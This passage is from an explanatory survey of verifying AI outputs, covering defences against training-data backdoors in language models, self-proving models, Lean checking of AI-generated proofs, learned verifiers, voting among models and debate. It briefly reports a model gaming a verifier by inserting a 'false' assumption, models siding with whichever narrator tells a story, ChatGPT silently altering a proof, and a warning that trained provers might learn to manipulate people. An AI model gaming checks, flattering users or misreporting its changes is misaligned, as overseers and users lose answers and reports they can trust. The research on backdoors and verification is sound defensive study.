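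This works if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension* of $F$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $F$ can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker changes at most one input in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. Christiano and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no defender can do better.

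When the defender has limited computing power, any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can disguise the change that inserts the backdoor.

Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, one input in $2^{30}$ reaches a given leaf at depth 30, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million reach leaves at that depth or deeper. An attacker who may change only a tiny fraction of answers has to put the trigger in a very deep leaf. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches a leaf that is too deep.

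The two theories protect against different attackers. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the function and the distribution of inputs, but not the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the targeted input, but not the population or its labels. The company picks the names on its secret list of taxpayers, so that case calls for mitigation.

In both, the defender does extra work after an input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that such work can be necessary. The paper constructs a task in which each question has many valid answers. On this task, a defence that computes after seeing the input resists attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The result relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns malicious inputs in general, not backdoors.

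### Backdoors planted through training data

One recent result gives defenders of language models some help without requiring an algebraic identity. Many known backdoors enter a model through *poisoned* training examples, whose labels teach the model a hidden rule for recognizing triggers. Blocking the triggers one by one is useless if the attacker can produce new ones, so the defender needs to learn the rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who conveys the rule to the model only through the labels cannot install one that nobody else can learn.

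Training on the poisoned examples produced a model that recognizes triggers, so the training procedure can learn the rule that identifies them. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and the attacker's success at installing it rose together with the defender's success at reconstructing it. When a secret key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. Published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics showed the same symmetry between attacker and defender.

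The theorem doesn't cover a maker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training, as in some of the undetectable backdoors of 2022. It also assumes the defender already has representative examples of triggers. These may come from attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack, but an attacker can make them hard to collect by using them sparingly.

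## Models trained to prove their answers

No known identity lets users correct a suspect model's predictions about images or language, but users don't need one if the model can prove each answer. A backdoor might still make the model give wrong answers on chosen inputs, but the model couldn't supply valid proofs for them.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls models trained to prove their answers *self-proving*. A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound for every input. The model learns to convince the verifier, and only has to succeed on most inputs.

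### Verifiability

The model receives an input $x$, gives an answer $y$, and then acts as the prover in an interactive proof that $y$ is correct. If the proof system has soundness error $s$, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, even if the model has learned the verifier's code.

A trained model will only imitate the honest prover imperfectly. Amit and colleagues therefore define a model's *verifiability* $b$ as the probability that the verifier accepts when $x$ comes from a stated distribution and the model supplies both the answer and the proof. An accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

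$$b = \Pr[\text{accepted and right}] + \Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}] \le \Pr[\text{right}] + s.$$

The model is therefore right with probability at least $b - s$. With a verifiability of 95% and a soundness error of 1%, it is right at least 94% of the time. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high verifiability, since a model may answer every question correctly and be unable to prove any of its answers.

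Verifiability is an average-case guarantee, but soundness applies to each wrong answer separately, so it also protects a user whose input is unusual. The soundness error $s$ should still be much smaller than the verifiability $b$, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be as high as $s/b$. If a model proves only 2% of its answers and $s$ is 1%, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

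In Blum and Kannan's checkers, the program answers only questions about its own problem, which is why satisfiability still has no known checker. A self-proving model can learn to send any message that a proof requires, so if training succeeds, such models could in principle cover every problem with an interactive proof (all of PSPACE).

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two integers. The proof is the pair of coefficients that an extended program for this problem returns. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and send the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier then checks that

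- 53 divides both numbers, which it does because $212 = 4 \times 53$ and $159 = 3 \times 53$;
- $1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53$.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

If the model answers 51, the verifier rejects it because 51 doesn't divide 212. If the model answers 1, the first check passes, but no coefficients can pass the second, because $212a + 159b$ is a multiple of 53 for all integers $a$ and $b$. The soundness error is therefore zero, meaning that every accepted answer is right. The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, while Euclid's algorithm for finding the divisor can take a long series of divisions.

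### Two ways to train the model

*Transcript learning* trains a model on recorded proofs. The trainer runs an honest prover with the verifier and saves the conversations that the verifier accepts. For common divisors, the honest prover is the extended Euclidean algorithm. The model then learns to predict the prover's side of each conversation token by token, beginning with the answer.

Let $A$ be the probability that the model's messages exactly match the recorded ones. Each training step is designed to increase $A$. The verifier accepts whenever the messages match, so the verifiability is at least $A$. It can be higher because there may be other valid proofs. For example, the coefficients 4 and −5 also prove the answer 53, since $4 \times 212 - 5 \times 159 = 53$, but they would count as a mismatch.

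Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after

$$\frac{4\,C^2 B_1^2 B_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Here $C$ is the largest number of tokens in a proof, $B_1$ limits the size of the parameters and $B_2$ limits how fast the model's log-probabilities change with them. A proof system with messages twice as long needs four times as many samples by this bound. The theorem assumes that some parameters within the limit $B_1$ give $A \geq 1 - \varepsilon/2$. It also assumes that $A$ is a concave function of the parameters, so that training can't get stuck at a lower peak, and this isn't generally true of neural networks.

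If the honest prover is too slow, the trainer can sometimes work backwards from the proof to the problem. Suppose the model must learn to supply the prime factors of $p-1$, which are hard to find when $p$ is a large prime. The trainer can multiply some primes together, add 1 and keep the result if it is prime. For example, $2 \times 3 \times 7 + 1 = 43$, which is prime. However, problems constructed this way may differ from the ones users have.

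*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no recorded proofs. The model produces an answer and a proof, and the trainer runs the verifier on them. If the verifier accepts, the trainer adjusts the model to make every token it produced more likely. If the verifier rejects, the trainer changes nothing. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the verifiability itself:

$$\nabla b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{accepted}} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \nabla \log p(\text{token})\Big].$$

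This is because $b$ is the sum of the probabilities $p$ of all accepted transcripts, averaged over inputs, and $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$.

The model learns nothing from verifier feedback until the verifier accepts one of its attempts. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, a batch of 2,048 has a 0.2% chance of containing a success. Amit and colleagues therefore begin with transcript learning, then switch to verifier feedback.

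### The transformer experiment

They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of integers up to 10,000. They drew the integers so that two-digit numbers were about as common as four-digit ones, and wrote them in base 210. An earlier study by Charton had found that transformers learn common divisors better in a base with many prime factors, and $210 = 2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7$. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs:

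| Training | Right answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The models gave correct answers much more often than they proved them. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, although only 1.2% were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. Even the best model failed to prove 4% of its answers, and about two thirds of those were right. As with Blum and Kannan's checkers, a rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

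The best model wrote out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before giving the coefficients. For 46 and 39, the algorithm produces the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, which lead to the coefficients −11 and 13. The verifier sees only the coefficients. To find out whether the models were just carrying out the steps they had seen in training, Amit and colleagues computed how often Euclid's algorithm finishes within that many steps. Every model proved its answers more often than that, so the models had learned to prove some answers that take more steps.

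The choice of base also affected verifiability. In a smaller experiment with 68 bases, verifiability rose by a few percentage points as the number of different prime factors in the base went from one to four.

Training with verifier feedback took four million updates and more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run of transcript learning with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the starting model's verifiability, 40% and 48%, and two for the final model's, 78.3% and 79.3%. On either figure, the starting model was weaker than the one with 60.3% in the table.

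### Verifiable rewards

Training on a verifier's verdicts has since become common for large language models, where it is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Amit and colleagues describe it as their method with an added penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The verifiers that give these rewards often provide less protection than the one for common divisors. Some compare the model's final answer with a stored solution, which works in training but can't check the answer to a new question. Others run tests on code the model has written. Users can run tests on new code too, but a program can pass them and still be wrong on other inputs, so there is no soundness bound.

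A weak verifier also affects what the model learns. Training makes accepted answers more likely, whether or not they are right. If the soundness error is tiny, the model can improve its score only by giving more right answers, but it may learn to give wrong answers if the verifier accepts some of them. One model did this when it put the assumption "false" into its programs to satisfy Verus.

### Proof assistants as verifiers

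A handwritten verifier for common divisors covers only one problem, but a proof assistant can check proofs from almost any part of mathematics. In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, people write theorems and proofs as code, which a small kernel checks. A language model that writes Lean proofs is a self-proving model whose verifier sends no queries. The verifier's soundness error is zero unless the kernel has a bug.

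In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

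According to Lean's reference manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports. Someone who receives Lean code from a stranger still has to confirm that Lean has checked the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises them to check that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last check, an author could add the theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

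The kernel can be wrong too, and Lean has had at least one soundness bug. A bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, so people have written versions in several programming languages. This matters most when nobody can read the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026, is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

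### Is it the right statement?

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wanted to state that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, but wrote only that 53 divides both. Lean would accept a proof of this, but it would also accept a proof of the same statement about 1.

In the transformer experiment, the handwritten verifier defined a correct answer before the model produced anything. When a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement the model wrote. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to check that statement and every definition it depends on.

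The October release shows why this is necessary. According to a passage from Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the release had Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered the main results, so only readers who assumed it did could be misled.

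Experts can also disagree about which statement should be proved. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. But a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, points out that the official description of the prize problem accepts a weak form of existence only if the proof also establishes further properties, and argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form. Lean can't settle that dispute, because both sides can accept that the formal theorem is true.

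### Is it the same proof?

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this corrected proof, even though the written proof was wrong.

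Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. For example, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't say the paper is wrong. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper has to check it separately.

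Better translation software can't remove this problem completely. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully.

### Verifiers that learn

For many tasks, nobody can write a formal statement or a verifier. For example, a customer may describe a program in English and want to know whether the code does what they asked. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed *prover–verifier games*, in which the verifier is a neural network too. The verifier learns from labelled examples to accept true claims and reject false ones. The prover is a stronger model that tries to get claims accepted, including false ones.

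Training such a pair should lead to an *equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. But an equilibrium may be useless as a proof system. Suppose most claims are false, the prover sends gibberish, and the verifier ignores the messages and rejects everything. The prover can't influence a verifier that ignores it, and the verifier can't learn anything from gibberish, so neither can do better by changing alone.

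Paradise (2026) explains in *Self-Proving Models* that when a proof is a single message, the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier only has to handle that prover. Suppose the prover sends a valid proof for every true claim and a blank message for every false one. A verifier that accepts anything except a blank message is then always right, but any other prover could fool it. If the verifier commits first, it has to prepare for the most convincing false proof that any prover could send, as soundness requires.

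Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that even this order can fail in Anil and colleagues' game if the players may use a wider range of strategies. They propose a game with many rounds of messages, in which the verifier tries to minimize

$$\max_{\text{true claims}} \Pr[\text{error}] \;+\; \max_{\text{false claims}} \Pr[\text{error}].$$

The first term measures completeness and the second measures soundness. The prover tries to make the first small and the second large. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits to its strategy first.

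Training may not find such an equilibrium, though, because it uses a finite sample of claims, while the two maxima cover every possible claim. The verifier must also account for the prover's best response, which the prover it trains against may not have found.

### Experiments with learned verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day first tried graph isomorphism, on 10,000 random graphs with about ten vertices each. They limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't solve the task alone. With their protocol, the verifier learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly, while the other protocols they tested brought no improvement. They attribute this to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for a matching vertex in the other. In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier can't do this because it never sends the prover a message.

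The second task was to decide whether a Python program meets a description in English. For each coding problem, the researchers took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. Half of these bugs took no more than seven single-character edits. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained both models on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

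Every protocol was more accurate than a verifier trained without a prover. The new protocol and a version with two provers did best, with an improvement of around 11%. But part of this advantage may have come from how the lone verifier was trained. It initially rejected too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose substantially.

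Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a larger project by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, who trained language models on Anil and colleagues' game over several rounds. The honest prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. The project's main aim was to make the models' solutions easier for people to read.

### Why soundness becomes an empirical question

The proof of soundness for common divisors covers every pair of integers and every possible prover, because it relies only on a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable proof for GPT-4o-mini as a judge of code. Researchers can only test it on particular programs with particular provers, so they must again estimate an error rate from samples. That estimate holds only for claims and provers like those in the test, and a stronger prover could search for cases the judge gets wrong.

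To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. The protocols with a prover mostly did much better on this measure than the lone verifier. But the measure misses many serious weaknesses. If the verifier is wrong about a program nine times out of ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten runs will be right and the case won't count. The bugs also came from GPT-4o-mini, which did not search for ones that this verifier would overlook.

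Repetition quickly reduces the soundness error of a handwritten verifier, but a learned verifier may miss the same bug in every round if it hasn't learned to recognize it.

Finding a learned verifier's mistakes therefore takes a prover that is good at exploiting them. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this means training powerful models to mislead weaker ones, and that such models might also learn to manipulate people.

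## Questions whose right answers only people can supply

There is no exact specification for checking which of two summaries of a report is better. The nearest thing to a right answer is what careful readers of the report would say, and asking enough of them takes time and money. Advice about a quarrel or a career has the same problem. A verifier can learn from readers' verdicts, but nobody can prove a bound on how often it will accept wrong answers in new cases.

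People often ask a language model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Some reword the question each time, and others ask several models. This resembles the self-corrector for arithmetic, which also runs a fallible program many times and takes a vote.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each reply is wrong 30% of the time. If 11 replies are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

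$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{11-k} \approx 0.078.$$

Voting has reduced the error from 30% to about 8%. But if the 11 replies are always right or wrong together, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

Real cases lie in between. Suppose the model always gets 20% of questions wrong, and on the rest each reply is wrong 12.5% of the time, independently. A single reply is again wrong 30% of the time. A vote over 11 replies removes nearly all the errors on the second group but none on the first, so it is wrong 20.1% of the time, and adding more replies can't bring this below 20%.

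Voting lowers accuracy on questions where most replies are wrong. If each reply is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 11 replies is wrong 75% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this effect for two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single reply, a vote over 64 replies was less likely to be right on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting raised accuracy a great deal on a few questions.

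Stronger models have a related problem. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems. A majority vote over 16 replies was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 replies in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the replies could have produced the right answer.

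### Why rewording is different from random splitting

The arithmetic corrector can fix a program that is always wrong on the user's input, because it runs the program on uniformly random inputs instead. Rewording a question doesn't have the same effect, because the new versions aren't random questions. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a flatmate and asks who was in the wrong. Every rewording describes the same quarrel from the user's side. If the model tends to agree with whoever tells the story, it will do so each time, and its average error rate over all questions is a poor guide to its error rate on this one. The two-call corrector for products, which kept the user's $y$ in every call, failed for the same reason.

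Rewording can only help with errors that depend on the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that such errors are common. They tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions, removing randomness from the replies and checking that the paraphrases kept their meaning, so that only the wording could change an answer. In the worst case, 47% of questions got conflicting answers.

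Yet a majority vote over the different wordings barely changed accuracy. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 38.3% to 38.4% on one set of factual questions and from 94.0% to 93.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. Faghih and colleagues got some improvement by having the model write its own paraphrases of the question.

### Comparing answers to related questions

The linearity test finds errors in a program without anyone supplying right answers. Software testers use a similar method, called *metamorphic testing*, for programs that satisfy no exact identity. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, such as leaving the answer the same, and compare the program's answers before and after the change.

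*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether a statement followed from a short description. It answered that the description left the matter open, but when given a paraphrase, it answered that the statement did follow. The tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

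Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier work and ran 36 of them on three models, in about 561,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. The equation $P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y)$ holds exactly for a program that correctly computes a linear function, so every failure proves an error. Relations between sentences are less reliable, since a synonym that fits one sentence may change the meaning of another.

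Passing a consistency test also proves less for these questions than for multiplication. A model that gives the same answer to every question satisfies every relation that requires two answers to match, just as a program that returns 0 for every product passes the linearity test. A theorem shows that a program that seldom fails the linearity test is close to a linear function, but there is no equivalent theorem for summaries or advice.

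A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on moral dilemmas by having it compare its own arguments and rewarding the ones it preferred. After training, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But when it was given everyday conflicts told from each side in turn, it agreed with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, almost as often as before training (45.3%). Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

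Telling the story from both sides exposes an error that rewording and reordering it do not. But someone has to suspect that error before they can design a test for it, and the test doesn't show who was in the wrong.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Asking another model varies the answers more than rewording the question does. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a model that judged conversations repeated 92% of its verdicts when its instructions changed, but agreed with other judge models on 77% to 90%. A second model is less useful the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

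Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on questions whose right answers came from people. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, their average error rate varies as much as that of

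$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

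More accurate models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but its vote less accurate.

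*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

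A panel can therefore do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. On one of Kohli's three sets of questions, the panel roughly equalled the best judge, and on the other two it did worse. But a user needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

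Panels of different models look better when compared with a weaker alternative, a vote among one model's own replies. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes this comparison. For replies by DeepSeek-V3.2, the panel chose the right answer more often, by 2.6 to 20 percentage points, on all four benchmarks that weren't nearly solved or too small to show a difference. Different models share many errors, but fewer than one model repeats across its own replies.

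Some questions have no right answer that a majority vote could find. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most replies compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. A vote would choose the river only because it is the most common metaphor.

### When a model revises its own answer

Language model researchers often use "self-correction" for a different procedure, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-corrector does not have the program revise its answers. A model that revises its answer works on the same question with the same knowledge, and there is no proof that the new answer will usually be right.

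*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that models often fail to improve their reasoning by revising their own answers unless they receive outside feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) does report clear gains on complex tasks, though revision was more consistent when the model could consult outside sources.

Average gains can hide many new errors. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models and counted corrections and new mistakes separately. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems by revising its answers, but it also changed 19.1% of its right answers into wrong ones. Revision still helped overall because so many of its first answers were wrong. A model that was right 90% of the time and changed the same share of its right answers into wrong ones would lose 17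 points and could regain at most 10 by correcting its mistakes.

Revising an answer is safer with new evidence. Ma and Zhang collected eight more replies to each problem and replaced the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the replies were further reasoning by the same model, they rarely changed the answer. When the model instead wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and at least six had to agree, the revisions corrected about 2.6 answers in every 100 and made no correct answer wrong. But no program can compute which of two summaries readers would prefer, so new evidence about that has to come from people.

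### Refereed learning: one look at the truth

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how to choose the more accurate of two opaque models while learning the right answer to only one question. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding each true answer takes a laboratory experiment. A careful human verdict could replace the experiment if the verdict on a given question were always the same.

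The verifier gets help from two competing provers, who may each want a different model to win. At least one of them is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which. In the simplest version:

1. The verifier draws random inputs and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports both models' answers and the true answer for every input.
3. If the provers agree on everything, the verifier accepts their reports, since one of them is honest.
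4. If they disagree, the verifier picks one disputed value and finds it out directly. This exposes one prover, and the verifier uses all of the other's reports.

A thousand inputs therefore take at most one experiment. But random inputs are a poor way to compare two very accurate models. Suppose the models differ on only 1,000 of about a billion inputs, and that one is right on 600 of these and the other on 400. A thousand random inputs would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of those 1,000.

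The verifier needs a random sample of the inputs on which the models differ, and the provers can supply one that the verifier can check. One prover states how many such inputs there are in the whole domain and in each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other prover points out which. They divide that half again, and after 30 rounds one input is left, which the verifier can check by running both models on it. The provers then swap roles. To draw a random disagreement, the verifier picks a random number, say 417, asks for the 417th input on which the models differ, and uses the same counting method to confirm that exactly 416 come before it. In this example, a vote over 101 such inputs picks the better model about 98% of the time.

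For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any permitted failure probability $\beta$, the chosen model's error rate is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times that of the better one, with probability at least $1 - \beta$. If the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. The number of sampled inputs grows as $1 + 1/\varepsilon^2$, but the verifier still queries the ground truth only once. If some errors are worse than others, the factor rises to $3 + \varepsilon$. With a single prover, the verifier would need the true answer for almost every input.

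The provers do the heavy computation. They may have to examine every possible input to find all the disagreements, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid exponential work. If the user accepts a small fixed amount of extra error, the provers need to examine only a sample of the inputs.

The method has two weak points when people supply the verdicts. If the one person the verifier consults gives the wrong verdict, the verifier will discard the honest prover's reports and use the other prover's throughout. And if both provers are models that make the same mistake, they will not disagree about it, so the verifier will never consult a person. This is a practical concern because current models share errors.

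### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides between them. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument if an honest debater can point to a single step that is wrong and easy to check.

The theory began with a 2018 protocol by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), that protocol needs debaters with unlimited computing power. A 2024 version works for debaters with limited computing power but covers fewer problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extends this to a broader class of problems that split into subquestions. Its method requires the final answer to be *stable*, meaning not too sensitive to changes in the answers to the subquestions. The paper also reports some positive signs from experiments in which language models served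 as both debaters and judge.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. It offers proofs that need only one prover, for computations that use human judgements. One of these proofs requires that the result stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. An average of several hundred ratings might meet this condition, but a verdict that depends on one disputed point would not.

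### A human verifier who makes mistakes

In these protocols, human judgements define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who checks a definite claim, possibly badly. In their example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, such as that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, and compares the times. If a check fails, the review ends. If enough checks pass, the organizer accepts the schedule.

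Let $q$ be the largest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the smallest probability that they do carry it out correctly. If the person makes a mistake, the false claim might pass anyway, so it passes each check with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The chance that a false claim passes all $n$ checks is at most the product of the $n$ values of $\bar q$. A true claim is sure to pass only if, in every round, the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistake. Adding checks therefore makes it harder for both true and false claims to pass.

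Zhang and colleagues work out a case with $q = 0.2$ and a model that always answers adequately. The person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check, as they tire. The targets are to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and a true one at least 80% of the time:

| Checks | Chance of accepting a false claim (at most) | Chance of accepting a true claim (at least) |
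|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% |
| 11 | under 0.00001% | 80.1% |
| 12 | under 0.00001% | 78.0% |

Only reviews of 2 to 11 checks are guaranteed to meet both targets. One check is too few to catch false claims, and with 12 or more the person may reject too many true ones by mistake.

For some tasks, no number of checks works. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and exactly one conflict, so a random check finds it 1% of the time, and the organizer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. Bringing the chance of accepting this schedule below 5% takes 332 checks. The chance of carrying out all 332 correctly is less than one in $10^{15}$, so the test gives no useful guarantee that a valid schedule will be accepted. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time, but a flawless review would still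 be extremely unlikely. The rule "reject if any round fails" suits a computer that carries out each check exactly, but a person would need a rule that allows for mistakes, such as repeating a failed check, and the error would have to be recalculated.

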